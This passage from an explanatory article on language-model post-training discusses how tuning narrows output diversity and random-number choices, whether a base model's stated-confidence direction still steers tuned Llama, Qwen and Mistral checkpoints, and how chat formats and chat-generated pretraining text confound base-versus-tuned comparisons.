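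Some of the variety lost in post-training consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the fall in diversity remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. A model that stops giving wrong populations for a city has improved, even though its answers vary less. Removing wrong answers can't explain the narrowing when a model is asked for a random integer, because every integer in the range is correct.

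OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, could be used to test this directly on numbers. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses its four released 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model and the versions after supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Ansari measured the distance from uniform only for the first and last. Computing the distribution for the middle two would show at which stage the distance grew and at which the favourite number changed.

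### Confidence directions that survive tuning

Tuning may change the numbers a model writes without erasing the information behind them. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this with stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence about the same question. The average difference between the hidden states behind ratings above 75% and those behind ratings below 25% gives a direction for high stated confidence, much like the vector in *CogBias*.

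They took the direction from each base checkpoint and added it to the hidden states of the matching tuned one. A strength of 1 means that the added vector is as long as an average hidden state. The average stated confidence, in percent, was:

| Tuned model | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 75.5 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 39.2 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 95.8 |
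| Mistral-7B | 37.6 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 80.5 | 90.2 |

The direction from the base model moved the ratings the expected way in all three tuned models, so tuning had not removed it. Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models may be overconfident because the numbers they state don't reflect a signal still present in their hidden states. On this view, tuning changes how the model turns its hidden state into a number.

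The experiment supports only part of that interpretation. It transferred the direction for the model's stated confidence. In the base Qwen model, that direction was almost at right angles to the one a separate probe used to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly. The successful transfer therefore shows that base and tuned models turn the confidence direction into words in a similar way, which suggests that some of the readout survived tuning. Showing that the accuracy signal survived would require applying the base model's accuracy probe to the tuned model.

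The large strengths also call for caution, because they may lower confidence partly by disturbing the network. In Llama, a strength of −0.25 lowered confidence by only 2 points, but −0.50 lowered it by almost 49. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the fall comes from the disturbance.

For other quantities, this result is only a hypothesis. Buckmann and colleagues found no single direction for "the requested number is high" that worked across county statistics, so a direction that raises stated confidence may not change an estimate of unemployment. A comparable experiment would train an unemployment probe on a base checkpoint and apply it to the tuned one. If the probe stayed accurate while the written answers changed, the readout would be the more likely cause of the change. But tuning can't be the only cause of gaps between probe estimates and written answers,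 because Yuchi and colleagues found a large gap in base checkpoints. The idea hardly applies to random integers, which have no true value for the hidden state to preserve.

### What a base and tuned pair can't show

Most comparisons of base and tuned checkpoints change the prompt as well as the model. West and Potts gave the base model a plain instruction, sometimes reworded. They gave Meta's tuned model the same request in its chat format, after a message calling it an expert at following human instructions. The prompt alone can matter. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that chat templates reduced the diversity of the output.

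Running the tuned checkpoint in both formats would separate the two effects. If $T$ and $B$ are the distances from uniform for the tuned and base checkpoints, the usual comparison is the sum of two differences:

$$T_{\text{chat}} - B_{\text{plain}} = (T_{\text{chat}} - T_{\text{plain}}) + (T_{\text{plain}} - B_{\text{plain}})$$

The total change in distance combines the effect of tuning under one fixed prompt with the effect of the chat format on the tuned checkpoint. Suppose the distance is 0.10 for the base checkpoint with the plain prompt, 0.50 for the tuned checkpoint with the same prompt, and 0.70 for the tuned checkpoint in chat. Tuning then accounts for 0.40 of the total change of 0.60, and the chat format accounts for the other 0.20. The split could differ if the effect of tuning were measured in the chat format instead, so it is best to test both checkpoints in both formats.

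The base checkpoint may not be a clean starting point either, because recent web text can include conversations with chat models, and developers may add synthetic questions and answers before post-training begins. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3's base checkpoint was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 Mix, then trained on another 100 billion of Dolmino Mix and on long texts. They don't say how much of either collection consists of chat transcripts or synthetic answers.

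Text generated by chat models could pass a tuned model's preferences to the next base model. Suppose a base model would give 17 a probability of 0.04 after reading only human text, but 15% of the relevant passages come from a chat model that answers 17 nine times in ten. A model that copied the mixture would give 17 a probability of 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.90, or about 0.17. If tuning then raised this to 0.90, someone comparing the base and tuned models would attribute to pretraining a preference that first arose during another model's post-training.

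Qwen3-1.7B's base checkpoint already favoured 17. This preference could have come from chat transcripts and synthetic answers in the pretraining data, but human writing about random numbers could also produce it. To separate these explanations, a developer could train two base models on the same text, add chat transcripts and synthetic answers to the training data of only one, and compare their distributions before any post-training.
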